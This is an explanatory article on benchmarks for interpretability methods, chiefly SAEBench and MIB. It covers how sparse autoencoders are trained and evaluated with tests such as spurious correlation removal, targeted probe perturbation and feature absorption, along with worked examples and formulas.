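# Benchmarks that score interpretability methods by how well they work on tasks

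## Interpretability methods and how they are scored

Interpretability is the study of which properties of its input a trained neural network represents, where it represents them, and how it turns them into an output. Engineers choose how a network learns, but the learning process sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and those numbers come without labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines mechanistic interpretability as the branch that examines a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, whereas behavioural studies look only at inputs and outputs. Mechanistic methods produce things such as a dictionary of concepts or a partial wiring diagram of the network. Researchers now test these products by using them on tasks and scoring the results. The two main test suites are SAEBench,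 which covers one family of methods, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers several.

### Activations, neurons and features

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token is represented by a vector of numbers called an activation. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so information from early layers can stay available to later ones. Researchers can stop the model partway, copy the activation at a chosen layer and token, and look for information in it. They can also change the activation and let the model continue running to see the effect.

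The simplest place to look is a single entry of the vector, called a neuron. A neuron would be easy to interpret if its value were high on the word "blue" and close to zero on everything else, and if raising it made the model write about blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its vectors have entries. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If the network uses those extra directions, each neuron helps represent many features. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

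If features are directions, an activation x is roughly a weighted sum, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature and each a is its strength on that token. This describes some concepts well and others badly. Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature only if it predicts whether a concept is present and affects how the model responds to that concept. The second condition is harder to check because it requires changing the network and observing the output.

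### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a set of directions from data, with no list of concepts to start from. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with its own direction and its own activation strength on each token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic design, which comes down to three equations:

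z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first equation, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step). This gives a long list z of latent strengths, most of them zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by its strength, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the loss, which is the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes the strengths towards zero, so a larger λ makes the description sparser but the reconstruction worse.

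Designers would like to penalise L0, the average number of latents active on a token. But small changes to the weights don't change this count, so it gives no gradient for training, and designers penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead. An SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or switching off any latents. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length one. The penalty also shrinks strengths when a feature is clearly present, and several later designs try to avoid this. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the k strongest latents on each token, without penalising their strengths, and sets the rest to zero.

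A latent has no name after training, so a person or a language model gives it one by reading the passages on which the latent is most active and guessing what they have in common.

### Probes, ablation, counterfactual inputs and circuits

The benchmarks combine SAEs with some older tools, such as probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a labelled concept. For example, a probe might learn to tell nurses from professors using the model's activations on short biographies. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

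Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or another value, to see what changes. If zeroing a few latents sharply lowers a gender probe's accuracy but leaves a profession probe's accuracy intact, those latents carried much of the information the gender probe relied on and little of what the profession probe used.

Setting a component's activation to zero may give it a value that it never takes in normal running, which makes the resulting behaviour hard to interpret. Activation patching avoids this by using a value that the component takes on another real input, called a counterfactual input. For example, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences in which Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers a nail to someone; the model should continue with "John". In one altered version John makes the offer, so the right continuation is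 "Nick". A researcher runs the model on both versions, copies one component's activation from the altered run into the original run, and checks the answer. If the answer shifts towards "Nick", the component carries information about who is giving and who is receiving.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. In the language model GPT-2 Small, the proposed circuit for the Nick-and-John sentences includes four attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that lower the probability of the giver's name. Researchers test a circuit by patching everything outside it and checking whether the model still behaves the same way.

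### The trouble with proxy metrics

The obvious way to grade an SAE is by the two quantities that its training trades against each other, sparsity and reconstruction. For years most new designs made their case in that way, by showing a better reconstruction at the same L0. Besides the squared error, papers report a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's ordinary error at predicting the next token, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. If the ordinary error is 2.0, the error with the reconstruction is 2.4 and the error with zeros is 12, the score is 0.96, although the model's error has risen by a fifth. The score also depends on the baseline. Some researchers use the average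 activation instead of zeros, which may raise the error less. If the baseline error were 5 instead of 12, the same SAE would score 0.87.

These metrics are proxies for what researchers care about, which is whether the latents help anyone understand or change the model. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical SAE that has infinitely many latents, exactly one of which is active at a time. It could give every possible activation its own latent. Reconstruction would be perfect and L0 could not be lower, but the dictionary would be a lookup table that explains nothing, because no latent would represent anything that two different activations share.

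Real SAEs show a milder form of the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares SAEs trained on two working image models with SAEs trained on a network with random weights. The SAEs reconstructed 58.7% to 91.5% of the variance on the random network and 64.9% to 94.1% on the working models, so the ranges overlap heavily. Classifiers of anatomical structures scored 0.907 and 0.912 (0.5 is guessing) using the working models' full activations, and the best SAEs kept more than 90% of that performance. On the random network, the SAEs reached only 0.606 to 0.651. These low scores are not the SAEs' fault, since a random network has less for any method to find, but the difference was barely visible in the reconstruction figures.

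Proxies can also rank competing designs wrongly. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in nested dictionaries, reconstruct slightly worse than the leading designs at a given sparsity but do much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) treats reconstruction error, sparsity and loss recovery as measures of how well the optimisation went, not of meaning. The proxies are still useful, because an SAE that reconstructs badly has lost part of what the model was using. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. The proxies also take little compute and need no labelled data, which helps explain why new work such as *Shaped SAEs* (2026) still reports loss recovered alongside the task-based scores.

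### SAEBench

SAEBench grew out of this dissatisfaction. In the blog post announcing a first version, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should judge SAEs by how well they work on downstream tasks, meaning tasks that someone does with the SAE's output. The 2025 paper has eight evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator does | What a good SAE shows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, with L0 | Replaces activations with reconstructions | Next-token prediction hardly suffers |
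| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent, then predict where it will be active | The predictions are right |
| Sparse probing | Trains a probe on only the few most relevant latents | The probe still detects the concept |
| Feature absorption | Looks for inputs where a general latent is wrongly inactive because a more specific one has taken over | Few such inputs |
| RAVEL | Swaps latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" | The model moves Paris to Japan but still has its people speak French |
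| Unlearning | Suppresses latents tied to dangerous biology | Biology answers get worse, other answers do not |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablates the latents behind a false cue in a biased classifier | The bias shrinks |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablates one concept's latents | Only that concept's probe suffers |

Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs for comparison, using one middle layer from each of two open language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs cover seven architectures, three dictionary sizes (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and a range of sparsities. The main comparisons use Gemma-2-2B because Pythia-160M, the smaller model, probably represents many of the labelled concepts only weakly.

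SAEBench tests SAEs and, according to the software's package page, *SAE Bench*, accepts any object that can encode an activation into latents and decode latents back into an activation. Researchers run the tests on their own machines and compare the results of each evaluation with stored results for the 200-odd baselines. On one consumer graphics card, a full run takes about 115 minutes per SAE after three hours of set-up. The package now includes a ninth test, a version of sparse probing with many more datasets. Many of the scores rise or fall with L0, so a single SAE's high score may be due only to its sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise running a new design at several sparsities, from about 20 to 200 active latents, alongside baselines that cover the same range.

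In the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls the suite the de facto standard but advises against using SCR and TPP.

### MIB

SAEBench can compare SAEs only with things that have the form of an SAE. MIB compares different families of methods, in two tracks. The circuit localization track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The causal variable localization track tests how well they locate a single concept within the computation, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Each method in this track supplies a featurizer, a function that maps an activation into a new set of features, and identifies which of those features hold the concept. SAEs and rotations of the activation space are both featurizers.

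Both tracks use four tasks: the Nick-and-John sentences (indirect object identification), two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of things, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The variable track also uses material from RAVEL. Researchers had studied the first two tasks heavily but not the last two. Mueller and colleagues chose this mix to test whether methods tuned to familiar tasks also work on less familiar ones. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small and a tiny fifth model that its makers trained to contain a specific circuit. Some models can't do a task well enough for researchers to study how they do it. GPT-2 Small, for example, answers 6% of the colour questions correctly.

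Entrants to the circuit track upload either an importance score for every component or connection, or nine circuits of increasing size. For each combination of task and model, the leaderboard returns two measures of faithfulness, which is how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. Entrants to the variable track upload an invertible featurizer and code that specifies which tokens to apply it to. Their score measures how often an intervention on the chosen features changes the model's output as the hypothesis predicts.

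Anyone can develop a method on MIB's public data, but the ranking is meant to be based on a private test set. For the Nick-and-John task, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public sets, which makes it harder to score well by memorising details. SAEBench, which researchers run themselves, has no comparable protection. Outside teams have since used MIB in a competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improved methods in both tracks.

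### Use, diagnosis and recovery

A high score means different things on different tests, and much confusion about these benchmarks comes from running the meanings together.

Unlearning is the task with the clearest practical use, since someone might want to delete a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and keep the rest. The test measures how well an SAE does this. A method that succeeds is useful even if nobody understands why it works, but it is less useful if a simpler method does better, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. This kind of test also depends on how much relevant knowledge the model has, and Gemma-2-2B had enough to make the deletion measurable on only one of the available question sets.

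The feature absorption test is a diagnostic. Detecting words that begin with S has little practical use, but a latent that seems to track such words and is inexplicably inactive on "short" would mislead anyone who relied on its label. The test can show that an SAE has this defect, but an SAE without it may still be useless for other reasons. Chanin left absorption out of the audit, reasoning that it does not measure general quality. Karvonen and colleagues describe absorption and sparse probing as "diagnostic in nature" and consider most of their other tests relevant to practical problems.

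Mueller and colleagues trained MIB's fifth model to solve the Nick-and-John task through a circuit they had specified in advance, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. They can therefore check a method's answer connection by connection, which makes this the most definite kind of test. But the model is less realistic, with only six layers and activations of 64 numbers. Nobody knows the full mechanisms of the four ordinary models, so MIB relies there on hypotheses about how the model works, some of them well supported by earlier research. A poor score can then mean that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong. On arithmetic, every baseline method did badly at finding a variable for carrying the one, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may contain no such variable.

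### Why SAEBench has no overall score

Unlike most benchmarks, the one by Karvonen and colleagues deliberately omits an overall ranking. They argue that users want different things from an SAE and that the eight metrics differ in scale and noise, so any formula for combining them would need arbitrary weights and could hide the trade-offs users most need to see. Their results show such trade-offs. A low L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction and the RAVEL and TPP scores and reduces absorption. They suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a reasonable compromise, but an overall score would have required deciding how much absorption to accept for a gain in interpretability.

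MIB's leaderboards do show averages, which are easier to justify because each covers a single kind of measurement over several tasks and models. Even so, the ranges of circuit scores differ so much between tasks that Mueller and colleagues rescale each score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging, so that no single task dominates. SAEBench has no overall score, so researchers who propose a new SAE can choose which results to emphasize, and they can still present a design that gains on two tests and loses on three as progress.

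## Removing one concept without harming others

If an SAE keeps two concepts in separate latents, a researcher should be able to delete one concept without affecting the other. SAEBench tests this with spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which both zero a few latents and measure the effect on probes. Both tests are based on SHIFT, a method for debiasing classifiers in which a person chose the latents to delete. SCR and TPP automate that choice, which changes what a high score means.

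### SHIFT: a person reads the latents

Classifiers often rely on unintended cues. Most remedies need labelled examples in which the cue doesn't match the correct label, and sometimes no such examples exist. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give an example from AI safety. If the behaviour that human overseers approve of and the behaviour they want coincide throughout training, no one can tell from the training data which of the two a model has learned to produce. The paper's method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), involves inspecting the classifier's internal features and removing those that should not affect its answers.

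They tried it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier had mostly learned to distinguish men from women, since its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

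To find the latents responsible, Marks and colleagues attached SAEs at many points in the model and estimated how the classifier's error would change with each latent at zero:

effect of latent a = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

Here m(x) is the classifier's error on biography x, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. Calculating each latent's effect exactly takes a separate run for every latent, so they approximated it from the slope of the error, measured at ten points between zero and the latent's actual value. They kept the 67 latents with the largest effects. For each, they read the passages on which it was most active and the words whose probability changed most without it. They judged that 55 were unrelated to profession (some promoted female-associated language in biographies of women) and set them to zero.

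| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on biased set | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and more training on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
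| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on either label, so SHIFT removed nearly all the dependence on gender. After further training on the same biased biographies, the classifier matched one trained on balanced data. For the comparison in the fourth row, the researchers used gender labels to choose the 55 latents. The person who had read the latents did at least as well without the labels. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

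The biographies are an easy test, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 10 of the 55 latents account for most of SHIFT's effect. These 10 belong to the SAE at the embedding, the vector the model assigns to each token before any layer processes it. Zeroing them alone gave 85.6% accuracy on profession. Zeroing the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%. Without using SAEs at all, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a new classifier on the first layer's activations gave 93.7%, as good as SHIFT with retraining. The same method gave 86.5% on layer 4, which the original experiment used.

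An SAE could therefore do well here with little more than latents for words like "she" and "her". The post acknowledges that this criticism applies more to the dataset than to SHIFT. Deleting words also requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas someone reading through 67 latents might discover it. This ability to find an unsuspected cue is SHIFT's most distinctive feature, and the automated versions lack it.

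### From a reader to a ranking

A test that needs a person to read dozens of latents is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software ranked the latents by their influence on the biased classifier. For each high-ranking latent, the model received the five passages that activated the latent most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five tokens whose probability the latent raised most. The model rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4, and the evaluator deleted the latents judged unrelated to the intended concept.

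The judge was only adequate. It tended to give a 0 to latents that were connected to a concept, so the team counted any score of 1 or above as a connection. They revised the instructions using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version without the judge, in which they trained a second probe to detect gender and deleted the latents that contributed most to it. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81 for the SHIFT-based test and 0.88 for TPP. SAEBench adopted the version without a judge to avoid the cost of the language model and any biases it might bring. With stored activations, the scores take seconds to compute.

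A correlation of 0.81 is high, but it leaves about a third of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. The versions with and without the judge also disagreed on an untrained SAE with about 9,000 latents active at once, which did relatively well on TPP without the judge. Karvonen and colleagues found that the two versions began to agree only once training had made the SAE sparser. Without the judge, an unreadable latent can count as a success if deleting it has the right effect on the probes, so the scores don't measure how well a human or AI could read the latents.

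The second change is that the method now requires gender labels, which are used to train the gender probe. Karvonen and colleagues note that this way of choosing latents corresponds to the fourth row of the table above, where latents were chosen using labels. SCR is thus an automated form of the baseline that SHIFT was compared against. It can show that an SAE has isolated a cue the evaluator already knows about, but it includes no step for discovering that cue.

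A person can read only so many latents, but SCR and TPP select them automatically, and software can delete 500 as easily as 5. In the post announcing SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues remark that automatic selection effectively removes this "intervention budget". The newer tests also apply the probe directly to the output of a single SAE, whereas Marks and colleagues deleted latents throughout the model and let later layers respond. The simpler setup can still do well on the original task, where one TopK SAE on Pythia-70M reached 90% accuracy on profession, compared with 88% for a set of 16 older SAEs. But the language model never runs with the latents deleted, so neither SCR nor TPP measures any change in its behaviour.

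### Spurious correlation removal, step by step

For the professor and nurse pair, an SCR run goes as follows.

1. The evaluator prepares a biased set, containing only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. A linear probe learns to separate professors from nurses using the biased set. Because gender works equally well there, the probe usually picks up some of both signals.
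3. A separate probe learns to detect gender, and the evaluator ranks every latent by its contribution to that probe.
4. The evaluator sets the top N latents to zero.
5. The biased probe, with no further training, classifies the balanced set again. The evaluator compares its accuracy on profession with its accuracy before the deletion.

The ranking in step 3 uses an attribution score:

I(a) = (d_a · P) × (mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples)

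Here d_a is the latent's direction and P is the vector of weights in the gender probe. The first factor measures how far one unit of the latent's activation pushes the probe towards one answer. The second measures how much the latent's average activation differs between the two groups. Suppose a latent has d_a · P = 0.5 and an average activation of 3.0 on biographies of women and 0.4 on those of men. Its attribution is 0.5 × (3.0 − 0.4) = 1.3. A latent for commas might push the probe just as hard, but if its average activation is 4.0 on both groups, its attribution is zero and SCR keeps it. SCR ranks latents by absolute value because a latent that signals "male" contributes to the bias as much as one that signals "female".

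An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, and swapping it in for the activation could disturb the probe for reasons unrelated to gender. The evaluator therefore adds the reconstruction error back after the deletion. The probe then receives the original activation minus the contributions of the deleted latents:

x′ = x − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_N d_N)

The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieved:

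SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set before the deletion, and A_abl is its accuracy afterwards. A_oracle, the ceiling, is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. In an invented example, accuracy is 0.62 before and 0.74 after, with a ceiling of 0.93. The score is (0.74 − 0.62) / (0.93 − 0.62), or about 0.39. If the deleted latents had also carried information about profession, accuracy might have fallen to 0.58, for a score of about −0.13. An SAE can therefore fail by leaving much of the gender signal in place or by also losing the profession signal.

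The test works only if the probe is biased to a suitable degree. On the balanced set, one answer can be right about both gender and profession only for the half of people who fit the stereotype. For the rest, any answer is right about one and wrong about the other, so the average of the two accuracies can't exceed 75%. If the probe already makes no use of gender, removing gender can hardly improve its accuracy, so the denominator shrinks towards zero.

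How much probes rely on gender or profession depends on the model and the training settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Pythia-70M relied mainly on gender, while those on the larger Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession. With large training batches, some Gemma probes matched gender less than 55% of the time. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture. Karvonen and colleagues also had to reverse the roles on Gemma, deleting profession latents to improve gender classification. For professors and nurses, the best result on any SAE raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. The reversed task makes little sense as debiasing, but it tests equally well whether an SAE separates the two concepts.

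SAEBench uses eight pairs. Four are pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, with gender as the unwanted cue: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher. The other four are pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as software and electronics, where the unwanted cue is whether the review is favourable. Sentiment probably depends less on a handful of words than gender does, so the review pairs should be harder to solve with latents for single tokens.

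### Targeted probe perturbation, step by step

SCR needs texts with two labels that an evaluator can make correlate, and few datasets have such labels. TPP works on any texts sorted into several classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions from Bias in Bios (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five categories of Amazon products.

For each class j, the evaluator trains a probe to tell that class from a random mixture of the others and records the probe's accuracy, A_j. The evaluator then uses attribution to choose N latents for each class, taking the sign into account because the aim is to delete latents that indicate, say, a dentist, not those that indicate the absence of one. For each class i, the evaluator zeroes that class's latents and tests every probe, recording the accuracy of the probe for class j as A_i,j. Five classes give 25 combinations of deleted class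 and probed class, and the two classes are the same in five of them.

The score is the average drop in accuracy on the targeted probes minus the average drop on the others:

TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_i,j) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_i,j)

The formula printed in both papers has the opposite sign. It subtracts the original accuracy from the accuracy after deletion, so a good SAE would score below zero. This must be a mistake, because Karvonen and colleagues say a high TPP score indicates well-separated concepts, and Chanin describes the score as a difference in damage and reports positive values.

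Here is an invented example with three classes. Each cell gives the drop in a probe's accuracy.

| Latents deleted | Dentist probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Architect | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Attorney | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The three drops on the diagonal average 0.20 and the other six average 0.02, so the score is 0.18 (the printed formula would give −0.18). An SAE whose latents for each profession actually represented professional biographies in general might lower every probe's accuracy by 0.20, and would score zero. An SAE whose chosen latents had no effect on anything would also score zero. When a TPP score is low, a researcher has to look at the matrix to tell which of these happened.

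TPP's scale is also less natural than SCR's, because TPP scores are not divided by a ceiling. If a probe starts at 0.95 accuracy and half of its test examples are positive, removing the concept entirely lowers its accuracy to about 0.5, so even a perfect SAE can hardly score above 0.45. The maximum is lower still for a model whose probes start at a lower accuracy, which makes TPP scores hard to compare between models.

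### Why zeroing is stricter than steering

SAEBench's unlearning test also suppresses latents, but it sets them to large negative values, a type of intervention called steering. Steering can succeed even when an SAE has spread a concept across many latents, because a large enough change to one of them can outweigh the others.

Suppose five latents each add 1 to a probe's score for "female", and the probe predicts "female" whenever the total is above zero. Zeroing one latent lowers the total from 5 to 4, so the prediction stays the same. Setting that latent to −5 times its usual value instead lowers the total to −1, which flips the prediction. Someone who saw only the flip might conclude that this one latent was the model's latent for "female". An evaluator who uses zeroing has to find all five latents to remove the signal completely.

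Karvonen and colleagues say that zero ablation tests both completeness, meaning that a small set of latents captures the whole concept, and isolation, meaning that different concepts have different latents. Setting a latent to zero is less of a worry than zeroing other components, because most latents are already inactive on any given token. But the test is strict. An SAE that allows good steering with one latent may score poorly on SCR because the rest of the concept lies outside that latent, even though steering can be enough for a researcher who only wants to change a model's behaviour.

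The result also depends on N, the number of latents deleted. If a concept is spread over 40 latents, its removal will look incomplete at N = 20 and may look complete at N = 100, but deleting 100 latents may also remove some that other concepts need. SAEBench runs both tests at N = 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500. Karvonen and colleagues report mainly N = 20, which they consider a practical number for a person to inspect. The designs' relative performance stayed much the same from N = 5 to N = 50, but not at N = 500.

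### What SAEBench found

Typical scores are well below perfect. On a 65,000-latent SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, Chanin measured an average SCR score of 0.17 at N = 10 and 0.35 at N = 500. The TPP score was 0.09 at N = 50 and 0.35 at N = 500. Given the audit's advice against both tests, the rankings below are best treated as provisional.

Matryoshka SAEs scored highest of the seven designs on both SCR and TPP when tested on Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues put the lead at 30% to 40% on the clearest tests, including SCR. The lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and it may shrink or vanish at smaller dictionary sizes. The original ReLU design scored lowest on both SCR and TPP. The other five designs were often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's tests.

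The SCR lead also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak representation of the labelled concepts. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the evidence for the Matryoshka advantage still comes from a single layer of Gemma-2-2B.

Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores, yet SCR at a fixed N fell for most designs as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, generally improved on SCR as they grew. SCR and TPP scores also got worse with width on the Gemma Scope SAEs, which range from 16,000 to about a million latents, for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

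The most likely explanation is feature splitting. An SAE with more latents may replace one broad latent with several narrow ones. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for dentistry, while a large one has separate latents for orthodontics, dental schools and clinic addresses. Deleting 20 latents would then remove less of the concept. Matryoshka SAEs would avoid this because their nested dictionaries keep the broad latents.

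A simpler possible explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by comparing widths at every N from 5 to 500, and designs other than Matryoshka still generally did worse when wider. The exception was the ReLU design, which improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though it started from the lowest scores of any design. Training may also be a factor, because all the SAEBench SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens and the largest dictionaries may have needed more.

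SCR and TPP scores are also highest at different sparsity levels, which is odd because both tests are built on the same operation. In the post announcing SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR was usually best at an L0 between 20 and 200, the range that researchers normally use. TPP kept improving as more latents became active, and the later paper reports better TPP scores at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, so deleting one concept damages others. That would explain the TPP results, but not why SCR, which also penalizes such damage, doesn't show the same pattern. The untrained SAE that did well with thousands of active latents suggests another explanation, that a dense dictionary may give the ranking more directions to choose from, including some that happen to line up with the targeted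 probe.

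## Feature absorption: features that stay silent where they should fire

Feature splitting probably explains why wider dictionaries do worse on SCR, but it is not always a problem. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found two latents for words beginning with L in one Gemma Scope SAE, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. Anyone looking for L-words needs both, but each does what its label suggests. Splitting can also leave no general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, periods and question marks with none for punctuation in general, which may be the concept the model uses.

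Feature absorption is a more misleading kind of splitting. The general latent still looks general, but it doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover. The S latent, for example, is inactive on "short" because a latent for that word fires instead. Someone who labels latents by reading their most active passages would see only the words the S latent does fire on. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses such as detecting bias or deception, where a latent has to catch every case.

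### Why sparsity training causes absorption

Karvonen and colleagues use pigs and mammals as an example. Every pig is a mammal, so if an SAE has one latent for each concept, both latents are active on every pig. Another SAE could have a "pig" latent whose direction includes the mammal direction, and a second latent for "mammal except pig". It would reconstruct pigs just as well with one active latent instead of two.

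Suppose that 10% of tokens are about mammals and 1% are about pigs. The two latents then add the following to L0:

separate latents: 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11

with absorption: 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

Absorption lowers the expected count by 0.01, the frequency of pigs. In general, if pigs have frequency p and other mammals have frequency q, absorption lowers the expected count from 2p + q to p + q.

SAEs often train on the sum of strengths instead of L0, so it also matters whether a small step towards absorption pays off. Chanin and colleagues prove that it does. Let m and g be the mammal and pig directions, at right angles and of length one, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

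mammal latent: encoder m − δg, decoder m

pig latent: encoder g, decoder g + δm

On a pig, the activation is m + g. The mammal latent has strength 1 − δ and the pig latent has strength 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)m + (g + δm) = m + g, which is exact for every δ. The expected sum of strengths, p(2 − δ) + q, falls as δ rises, so training pushes towards full absorption without making the reconstruction worse.

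The proof lets the length of the pig latent's direction exceed one, which most designers forbid. If lengths are fixed at one, the pig latent's strength has to rise to √2 at full absorption, so absorption lowers the penalty by about 0.59p instead of p. The incentive to absorb is therefore weaker but still present, and the reduction in L0 is the same.

Small simulations gave the same result. With four independent features, an SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature (the child) could appear only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stayed silent whenever the child was present. When the parent feature's strength varied a little, absorption was only partial. In one case, the parent latent's strength dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child was present. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens and has no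 sparsity penalty. In this SAE, using one fewer latent on a token leaves one more to improve the reconstruction of another token.

### The first-letter test

Measuring absorption in a real model requires a general concept with reliable labels. Chanin and colleagues chose first-letter spelling because a word's first letter is unambiguous and Gemma-2-2B is good at naming it.

1. The evaluator collects the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, apart from an optional leading space. On 80% of them, the evaluator trains a linear probe for each letter. The probe's direction serves as the true "starts with S" direction.
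2. The evaluator finds the main latents for each letter by k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the k most relevant latents. The best single latent always counts as a main latent. If adding the next one raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, the evaluator treats it as part of a split and adds it to the main latents. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when active with how many cases it catches; 1 is perfect.)
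3. On the remaining 20%, the evaluator looks for words that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents miss.

The 0.03 rule is meant to keep harmless splits from counting as absorption. For L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08. For N, which had no such split, adding another latent never raised F1 by as much as 0.01.

The original metric then checks whether another latent has replaced the main ones. The evaluator asks the model for the word's first letter, ablates latents at the word's token, and measures how much the correct letter's score falls relative to the average score of the other letters. A word counts as absorbed if all the main latents are inactive, one other latent has an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's, and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed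 words divided by the number of words the probe gets right.

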